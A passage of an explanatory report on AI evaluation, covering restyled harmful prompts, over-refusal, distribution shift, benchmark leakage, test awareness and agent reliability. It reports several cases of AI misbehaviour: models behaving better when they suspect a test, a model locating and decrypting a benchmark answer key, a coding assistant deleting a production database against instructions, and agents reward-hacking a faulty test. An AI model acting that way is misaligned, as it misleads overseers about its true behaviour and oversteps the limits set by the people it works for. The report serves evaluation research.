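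Other altered prompts have produced even larger differences. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 31 models, unsafe answers rose from about 4% on plain requests to about 56% on restyled ones.

Gaps this large are unlikely to be chance, but their size depends on what changed besides the style. A restyled request may be vaguer or ask for something less dangerous, which would make answering it more acceptable. Testers can check this by having people judge whether both requests in each pair ask for the same harmful help, without seeing any system's answers. Checkers also need to judge whether an answer contains anything a person could use to cause harm, because an answer in the requested style may contain very little that is usable.

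### When the judge misreads the answer

MLCommons uses the same judge for both tests so that the results are comparable. That judge has a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. If these are the shares of unsafe and safe answers that it marks wrongly on each test, a perfectly safe system would score only 70.3%, and a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 11. The published gaps would then be too small.

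Unusual text could have the opposite effect. For example, a system might give safe answers 90% of the time on both tests. If the judge wrongly marks 5% of safe answers to plain prompts as unsafe but 30% of safe answers to altered ones, and wrongly marks 17.1% of unsafe answers as safe on both tests, the measured scores are 87.2% and 64.7%. The scores differ by more than 22 points although the system behaved equally well on both tests. MLCommons considers the judge's error rates too high for important decisions. Measuring the judge's error rates separately on plain and altered prompts would show whether the errors widen or narrow the gap.

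### Harmless requests in the same style

A system can eliminate its Resilience Gap by refusing requests that look unusual. Suppose it gives unsafe answers to 4% of harmful requests in both the plain and altered styles, but refuses 3% of harmless requests in the plain style and 60% in the altered one. Its gap is zero, yet it refuses most harmless requests written in the altered style. To detect this over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, testers need to include harmless requests in both styles.

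Existing over-refusal tests cover only part of the problem. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses XSTest to report refusals of safe and unsafe requests separately. The paper also scores refusal and harm separately, because a reply that doesn't refuse may still contain no harmful help. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts indirect refusals as well as direct ones, so a model can't improve its score by politely avoiding the question.

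Older tests may be too easy for newer models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on several collections of harmless prompts and found the classic collections close to saturated, which leaves little room to tell models apart. A model that does well on them may still over-refuse the same requests when they are phrased in an unfamiliar style.

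The opposite control consists of requests that a system should clearly refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biological research prompts, includes 15 of these and sets the expected refusal rate for a well-aligned model at 95% or higher. A model tested once on each prompt has to refuse all 15 to reach that rate, because a single missed refusal lowers it to 93.3%.

### An opponent who adapts

MLCommons keeps its altered prompts secret, which makes it harder for developers to train a system to pass them. The score is still an average over a fixed set of prompts. An attacker needs only one success and can choose the next attempt after seeing why the last one failed.

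Even blind repetition helps an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, 50 attempts would succeed at least once 78% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker will usually do better than someone who picks from a list at random. A small Resilience Gap is therefore evidence only about known methods, and the system may have learned to recognise prompts of that kind. To measure resistance to an adapting opponent, testers need people or software that revise each attempt in response to the last, with a stated limit on the number of attempts.

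## New data, new places and later dates

However much testers alter an item, it keeps most of its original subject matter, as well as its source and date. For example, a reworded mathematics problem still describes the same shopping trip, and a blurred photograph still shows the same dog. Systems in use must also handle new subjects, places and dates, so testers have to collect new data as well. Collecting new data costs more than altering old items, and the results are harder to interpret because testers no longer control exactly what changed.

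### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be an input, such as a customer's message, and y its correct answer. The probability of meeting a particular pair splits into two factors in either of two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of answer y given input x. The standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes:

- Covariate shift changes the inputs, p(x), but not the link between input and answer, p(y | x). The shop with the 30-day refund rule starts to receive dictated messages full of transcription errors, but a kettle bought 20 days ago still qualifies.
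- Label shift changes the share of each answer, p(y), but not what the inputs for each answer look like, p(x | y). In winter, more of a clinic's patients have flu, with the same symptoms as in summer.
- Concept shift changes the link itself, p(y | x). If the shop cuts its refund period to 14 days, the same message about the kettle should now get a refusal.

A tester can often detect covariate shift by comparing old and new inputs, without knowing the correct answers. Concept shift can leave the inputs looking the same, so the tester needs newly checked answers to find it.

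Real shifts often mix these kinds. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous, so ink predicted cancer in the training photographs. That clue is missing if the system is used before a doctor has marked anything.

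### Collecting a benchmark a second time

The most direct way to check a benchmark score is to build the benchmark again. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They took new pictures from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

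Every model did worse on it, by 11 to 14 percentage points for most. To explain the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. If A is accuracy, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the wider populations of images behind them, then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The last bracket is chance, which rarely exceeds one point at this sample size. The first is the advantage that developers gained by tuning their models to the old test set for years. If this were the main cause, later models, which had been tuned more, should have improved less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed, with AlexNet 64th on both.

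That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the two populations. Recht and colleagues recovered almost exactly the original scores by keeping only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, so small choices in how people select images can change scores a great deal. "Easy" here means easy for the classifiers. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites research showing that people do about equally well on the old and new test sets. A buyer could therefore have used the old benchmark to choose between two classifiers, but not to predict how often either would be right.

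### Accuracy beyond the trend

Because better models generally do better on new data too, a high score on the new set may reflect general accuracy and no special robustness. Taori and colleagues separate the two with a measure called effective robustness:

ρ = (accuracy on the new data) − β(accuracy on the old data)

Here β is the accuracy on the new data that the trend across ordinary models predicts. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues found a trend of roughly

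β = 1.11 × (accuracy on the old data) − 20.2

with accuracies in percent. These four invented models show how the measure works:

| Model | Old data | New data | Trend predicts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 0 |
| B | 90% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 0 |
| C | 80% | 72.0% | 68.6% | +3.4 points |
| D | 70% | 61.0% | 57.5% | +3.5 points |

Model B has a smaller robustness gap than A (10.3 points against 11.4), but only by the amount its higher accuracy predicts. Models C and D both do better than the trend, but D classifies fewer new images correctly than any of the others. If D is a version of A retrained for robustness, the retraining lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on the new images, where it was supposed to help. Taori and colleagues call this comparison between a retrained model and the original relative robustness, and recommend that developers look for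 a gain both there and against the trend.

The straight line above predicts a negative score for any model scoring below about 18%. Taori and colleagues avoid this by fitting their trend on a log-odds scale. A tester with results from four or five models can't estimate a trend well enough to say that one of them beats it by three points.

### Do altered images predict results on new ones?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, some with artificially altered images and others with unaltered images from new sources. Models that performed well on images with blur, noise or other artificial changes often had little or no extra robustness to the unaltered images. Most techniques designed to improve robustness gave no benefit on those unaltered images.

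Training on much more varied data was the main exception, but it didn't always work and the gains were small. On new collections of photographs, the best effective robustness highlighted among accurate models was about 2 points, and one model trained on 300 million images was slightly below the trend. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks beat the trend by an average of 6.7 points on a test using neighbouring video frames, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points, so most of them were in the position of model D.

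This is the best evidence that altered items can't replace fresh data. It comes from image classifiers of 2020 and earlier, so the same numbers may not apply to language models, but the underlying reason does. A program that adds typing errors to old questions can't produce a question about a law passed last month, and even templates that generate new numbers keep the old stories.

### Scoring by the worst place

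New data can come from somewhere specific. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which every example has a label for its origin, such as a hospital, a camera or a region. In one, developers train a tumour detector on tissue slides from some hospitals and test it on slides from a different hospital. In others, every group appears in training but some are rare, and the score is the accuracy in the worst group:

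worst-group accuracy = min over groups d of (accuracy in group d)

One of these tasks is to identify land use in satellite images taken later than the training images. A standard model was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa, its worst-group score.

The worst-group score is a minimum, so it is sensitive to chance, especially when some groups are small. Testers should report the number of items in each group alongside the score.

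WILDS also can't show how often a change of place hurts performance, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets in which it did. They list several others in which accuracy barely fell, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations and the classification of product reviews from later years. A new place is a reason to test a system, even though it may perform well there.

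### Fifty copies of the same model

Underspecification, the problem of equally good systems behaving differently on new data, makes performance on such data harder to predict. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers with the same data, design and procedure. They varied only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting values and the order of the training examples. They tested all 50 on the standard ImageNet images, on heavily corrupted versions of those images, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings.

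| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

If the scores of 50 models follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2.4 points implies a gap of roughly 11 points between the best and worst. The same calculation gives a gap of half a point on the standard images. Scores on the standard images also did little to predict which models would do well on corrupted ones, since no correlation between the two was statistically distinguishable from zero. The ObjectNet row is less alarming because all 50 models did about equally badly.

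D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a medical system. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. The new-camera set was small (287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test), but sample size alone doesn't easily explain the difference. Two copies' risk estimates were similarly reliable on the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth.

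A model's average score can be accurate and still not distinguish a trained copy that works with the new camera from one that doesn't. Certification should therefore apply to one trained version and be based on tests in the conditions of use. If the developer retrains the model, even with the same code and data, those tests have to be run again. A developer can also train several copies and keep the one that does best with the new camera, but will then need further photographs to confirm the result, because that copy may have done best by chance.

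### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

The usual measure of such a score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* measured 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays. The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

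The problem extended beyond one hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three outside studies with more than 900,000 cases and got 0.65, though results varied greatly between sites.

Some of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. Epic used billing codes, while the 2021 study used a clinical definition. The University of Michigan reported in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that one of the study's researchers said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. Changing the definition of the outcome changes p(y | x), so this is concept shift, even though the patients hadn't changed. The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an alert based on those orders may come too late to be useful.

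Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But all four systems had adjusted the new version to their own data, so the study doesn't show how well it would do at a hospital that skipped that step.

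A single alarm setting also wouldn't have worked for all four systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct.

Label shift alone can change the share of alerts that are correct. At Oregon Health & Science University, 6.4% of the visits studied involved sepsis, and the model gave false alerts in 12% of the visits without it. Per 1,000 visits, it gave about 38 correct alerts and 112 false ones, so about a quarter of its alerts were correct. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1.8% of visits involved sepsis. If the model had caught the same share of cases and raised false alarms at the same rate there, it would have given 11 correct alerts and 118 false ones per 1,000 visits, so only 8% of its alerts would have been correct.

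Measured performance also depends on how studies count predictions. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and studies often judge it by each patient's highest score before sepsis begins. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when they used this method and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Both figures are valid, but the lower one is closer to what a nurse sees from one alert to the next.

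Wong and colleagues report that, as of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version despite the 2021 result.

### Waymo on the freeway

Driverless cars have the same problem, even though their average safety record is very good. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found similar results. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police.

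On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to drive around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" and said similar incidents had occurred in May, according to the Associated Press report *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets but kept its cars running on city streets.

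These events don't contradict the 82%. The human figure in Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The cars in the IIHS study didn't drive on freeways either, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025, so freeways were new to the system, and closed lanes full of workers are rare there. A car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone also isn't counted as an injury crash.

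Even a serious weakness on freeways might not show in the overall crash rate. If freeways made up 5% of the miles and the cars had twice as many injury crashes per mile there, the overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still be 81%.

Breaking the results down by place helps only if each place has enough data. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but 4% more in Austin. Austin would have set the worst-group score, but the whole study contained only 64 driverless crashes, and Waymo had just begun limited service there. With 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different kinds of crash, but the early result was probably largely bad luck.

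### Questions written after training

Language models learn from vast amounts of public text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers, so a high score may reflect memory. To check this, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) applied the ImageNetV2 approach to GSM8K. People wrote new problems to match the originals in style and difficulty. Some models lost up to 8 points on the new problems, while the strongest lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original problems tended to lose more, as would be expected if those problems had leaked into the training data, but the relationship was only moderate.

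Another check is to compare a model's results on problems published before and after the end of its training data. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) allows this by collecting programming contest problems with their publication dates. One of DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on the later problems.

A drop of this kind doesn't prove a leak, because the later problems may be harder. A second model with more recent training data can serve as a control. Suppose an older model scores 80% on problems from before its cutoff and 65% on later ones, while a newer model, trained after all of them were published, scores 82% and 76%. The newer model's 6-point drop is a rough estimate of the later problems' extra difficulty. The remaining 9 points of the older model's drop may come from leaked items. For questions about the news, they may also come from facts too recent to be in the older model's training data,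 so this comparison works best for subjects like mathematics, where the answers don't depend on the date.

Test questions are no longer new once a tester publishes them. Keeping them secret helps, so NIST has a programme of tests on undisclosed data.

The correct answer to a question can also change over time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The answers were often accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented old facts as current or missed a change in a policy or statistic. Several also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Both errors are failures under concept shift, because the right answer to the same question depends on when and where someone asks it. A benchmark that stores one answer per question can penalise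 a system for being up to date. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often such errors occur in general.

### Other languages

Testing a system in many languages takes people who know each language well, so several governments share the work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are nine countries and the European Union. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

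*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise led by Singapore. Participants tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. Both a judge model and people marked the answers. The safeguards' strength varied with language and type of harm, and so did the judge model's reliability.

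A lower safety score in Telugu could come from the tested model, from a translation that changed the request, or from a judge that assesses Telugu poorly. Human marking in every language helps separate these causes. Translated questions also keep their original setting, so a question about an American tax form is still about America. According to Singapore AISI, the network's directors stressed at a December 2025 meeting that tests should reflect a system's setting and its real users.

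### When a system recognises the test

A test may itself introduce a distribution shift. If test items look different from real inputs and the system responds to that difference, the results may not carry over to real use, even when the questions are new and the setting is right.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 datasets and asked models to classify them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. The models were asked to make this distinction, and a model may not make it unprompted.

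Unprompted remarks that a conversation may be a test are a more direct sign that a model recognizes tests, though it may recognize some without mentioning them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated safety audit.

Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for covert actions, such as withholding information that a task required. They found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it didn't.

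Suppose a system breaks a rule in 1% of the tasks it treats as tests and in 5% of all others. If it treats 80% of test tasks and 5% of real ones as tests, the measured rate is 1.8% and the rate in use is 4.8%. Adding test items would make the 1.8% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

In 2026, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require long web searches. On two of them, the model worked out that it was probably facing a benchmark, identified which one, then found and decrypted the answer key. On nine others, it came across leaked answers during ordinary searches. Eleven questions barely affect the average score, but a tester who reads only the final answers would count any correct ones among them as successful research.

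Testers can measure how much a system's behaviour changes when it recognises a test by giving it the same task twice, once with the usual signs of a test, such as placeholder names and an implausibly tidy set of files, and once with material from real use. If the system breaks rules more often in the realistic version, the score from the artificial version is too favourable.

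## Agents that act over many steps

A chatbot that misreads a refund request gives one bad answer, which the customer can question. An agent handling the same request looks up the order, checks the policy, issues the refund and emails the customer. If it opens the wrong customer's order at the start, it can do every later step correctly and still refund the wrong person. While the agent works, tools can fail, databases can return data in new formats, and the agent's own actions can change the records it reads next. Some of those actions are irreversible. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

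### Twenty steps at 99%

If a task takes twenty steps and an agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it has a 36% chance of completing a 20-step task in which every step must succeed. To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent would need to get 99.95% of its steps right.

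This is a rough guide, because agents can recover from mistakes. An agent that corrects four in five of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.2% per step and would complete about 96% of the tasks. Mistakes may also cluster. If they all fall in a tenth of the tasks, where the agent gets 90% of steps right, the average is still 99% per step, but 91% of tasks succeed. But an unnoticed mistake can also leave false information in the agent's notes and cause further mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues list the growth of errors over long tasks as an open research question.

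Whether an agent recovers depends on the kind of error. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) record an agent's run, then repeat it with one tool response changed. Their weakest agent, which used a Llama model, responded acceptably to a tool timeout in 3 of 10 scenarios. Adding an automatic retry raised this to 10 of 10. Out-of-date information is harder to detect than a timeout because it looks like any other information. When the tool returned it, the agent passed only 3 or 4 of 10 scenarios, whichever fix they tried.

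### The same customer eight times

Yao and colleagues devised pass^k because a company needs its customer-service agent to succeed on every attempt. In τ-bench, their benchmark for such agents, a language model plays a customer with a request. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. The instructions given to the simulated customer allow only one correct outcome. A program compares the final database with the expected one and checks that the agent's messages included any information the customer needed.

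GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the 115 retail tasks, but it succeeded on all eight attempts for only about 25% of the tasks. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, it would have done so for only 2% of them, so the agent succeeded reliably on some tasks and inconsistently or almost never on others. The simulated customer words its messages differently on each attempt, so the drop from 61% to 25% reflects both the agent's own randomness and its sensitivity to how the conversation goes.

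### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues developed the most complete set of measures for agents, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They define twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
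| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Whether cost, time and similar quantities stay steady |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with altered data formats ÷ normal accuracy |
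| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool faults ÷ normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which it broke no rule |
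| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks in which it did |

They cap the robustness ratios at 1, so an agent gains nothing by doing better under a perturbation.

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 0.04 if the split is three to two, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 1 if all succeed or all fail, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect score.

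The group's preprint covered 14 models, and the final version covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The group set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so the scores may overstate the performance of agents that normally run at a higher temperature.

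### Rewordings, new formats and broken tools

For the prompt test, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways to resemble a hurried user's typing, with abbreviations, typos and missing words. For the environment test, a program changed how tools presented their data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". For the fault test, a program simulated problems such as timeouts, server errors and cut-off responses in 20% of tool calls.

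Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard, gives scores for 15 agents. On average, they kept 97% of their normal accuracy under tool faults, 95% with altered formats and 86% with reworded instructions, where individual agents ranged from 76% to 96%. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures yet remain sensitive to phrasing. Rewording caused more trouble on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a different web search, than on τ-bench, where the tools leave fewer ways to go wrong.

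The fault test was much milder than the 20% failure rate suggests. According to the published code, the fault injector retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls end in a fault that reaches the agent. An agent that makes ten calls has roughly a 19% chance of meeting at least one. The comparison is therefore between changing every instruction and causing a fault in about one call in fifty.

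Some of the rewordings are questionable too. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published variant asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country and its capital. The group describes automatic filters for formatting and length, but no human check that the difficulty stayed the same.

Tests with harsher faults give less reassuring results. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based their mix of faults on problems that developers had reported with tools using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They ran 25 tasks with two sizes of the open model gpt-oss in three agent frameworks. The faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished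 at least 88% of their runs in every combination of model and framework, so they mostly delivered poor results instead of stopping. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its normal score than the 20-billion-parameter model.

About 91% of the faults in this mix were permanent, so a broken tool stayed broken. Developers are more likely to report faults that persist, so Iannillo and colleagues treat their mix as a stress test, not an estimate of everyday conditions. The faults may also have made some tasks impossible, and an agent that honestly reported the problem would still get a low completion score.

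Mazumder and Lia avoid this problem by scoring how the agent responds. If a tool times out, the agent passes if it acknowledges the failure and doesn't invent a result. Across five agent set-ups, the pass rate was 92% for faults such as timeouts, error messages and refused access, but 48% for silent faults, where the tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without an error message. In one scenario, the agent had to find India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, clearly dated. Three of the five set-ups presented it as current. Mazumder and Lia wrote the silent-fault scenarios themselves, ten for each type, so the 48% is little guide to how often agents encounter such data in use. But the pass rate was lower for silent faults in all five set-ups, so testers who inject only timeouts and error messages will miss the faults that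 agents handle worst.

The fault rate also needs a unit. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies its rate to each step, so longer tasks are more likely to have a fault. At 10% per step, a three-step task has a 27% chance of at least one fault and a ten-step task has a 65% chance.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues averaged consistency, robustness and the Brier score into one reliability score. They found that this score rose only slightly over two years of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

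The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and the pattern was the same. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The dashboard has no results yet for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable.

Part of the contrast comes from the scale. Across the 15 agents, accuracy runs from 17% to 80% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Even the weakest agent scores well on reliability because it fails consistently (its outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth highest) and because most robustness scores are near their maximum. The best agent covers 76% of the distance from the lowest score to a perfect one on accuracy and 58% on reliability, so reliability lags, but by less than the raw ranges suggest.

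The separate measures are more useful to someone deploying an agent. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Calibration improved in newer models, so their average confidence is closer to their actual success rate. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, did not reliably improve. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence gave almost no indication of which tasks they had failed, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A company can't yet rely on most of these agents to pick out the cases a person should check.

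### When the answer key is wrong

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. They also ran the full set for comparison. On the clean tasks, accuracy rose and predictability improved for nearly every agent, mostly because of better calibration. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

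For example, suppose an agent is 90% confident on each of 50 tasks and completes 45 of them correctly, so it is perfectly calibrated. If faulty answer keys mark ten of those 45 as failures, its measured success rate is 70%, and it appears overconfident by 20 points. The faulty keys may not lower consistency at all, because a task that no correct answer can pass fails in every run. Removing such tasks can even lower the consistency score. The benchmark's retail and airline tasks have since received corrections, and *SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation for Southeast Asian languages, uses the corrected tasks.

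A correct answer key can also make scores unreliable if the agent can reach it. The Princeton group found that its GAIA set-up stored the answers in a folder the agent could open and revealed the benchmark's name in file paths. Agents also went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The group fixed these problems before producing the final results. It also corrected its formula for outcome consistency after outside readers noticed that the old one scored any task with mixed results as zero, even if the agent succeeded in four of five attempts.

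### How serious was the failure?

Two file-management agents may each fail 20% of their tasks. If one puts files in the wrong folder and the other permanently deletes them, their accuracy is the same but nobody would consider them equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the worst violation in each task is. They weight a low-severity violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a high one at 1. The risk is

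risk = (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those tasks)

Suppose one agent commits a minor violation in 10 of 100 tasks, and another commits a serious one in 2 of 100. If a minor violation has a weight of 0.25 and a serious one has a weight of 1, the first agent's risk is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 and the second's is 0.02 × 1 = 0.020. The second looks safer, even if it deleted two databases. If a serious violation counted ten times as much as a minor one instead of four, the second agent would have twice the risk of the first. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement about how much worse a serious violation is. Testers should report the number of violations at each level and whether the damage was reversible. For similar reasons, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, where good average behaviour could hide a rare disaster.

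The severity score can also mislead when read alone. An agent with eight minor violations and two serious ones has an average severity of 0.4. If its developer eliminates the minor ones, the average rises to 1, even though the agent has become safer.

GPT-4o rated severity from 0 to 10 in this study. Its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposed personal data as an example, but the formula converts that range to medium and gives it half the top weight. This makes failures look milder, so the finding that most violations were low to moderate in severity warrants some caution. The researchers list human validation as future work. The decline in violations among recent models is less affected because it doesn't depend on the weights. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

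Scoring severity requires the full transcript, including every message, tool call and tool response. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can break policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still leave the database as expected. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips an identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. No harm follows because the caller is the real customer, but the agent could also skip the check for a stranger who guessed a reference. Rabanser and colleagues' judge must quote evidence from the transcript for each violation, so a person can check the verdict.

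The agent's final message does not reliably show whether its answer rests on evidence from the tools. In the tests by Iannillo and colleagues, the agent gave a plausible answer without such evidence in 27 of the 450 runs with faults, and in 17 of those 27 it had called no tool.

### A teammate's cheat

An agent's surroundings may also include other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) kept the task and rules the same and changed what agents could see of their teammates' work. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the work properly.

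Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. The right behaviour in every condition was therefore to stop and explain. Most of the 17 experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna.

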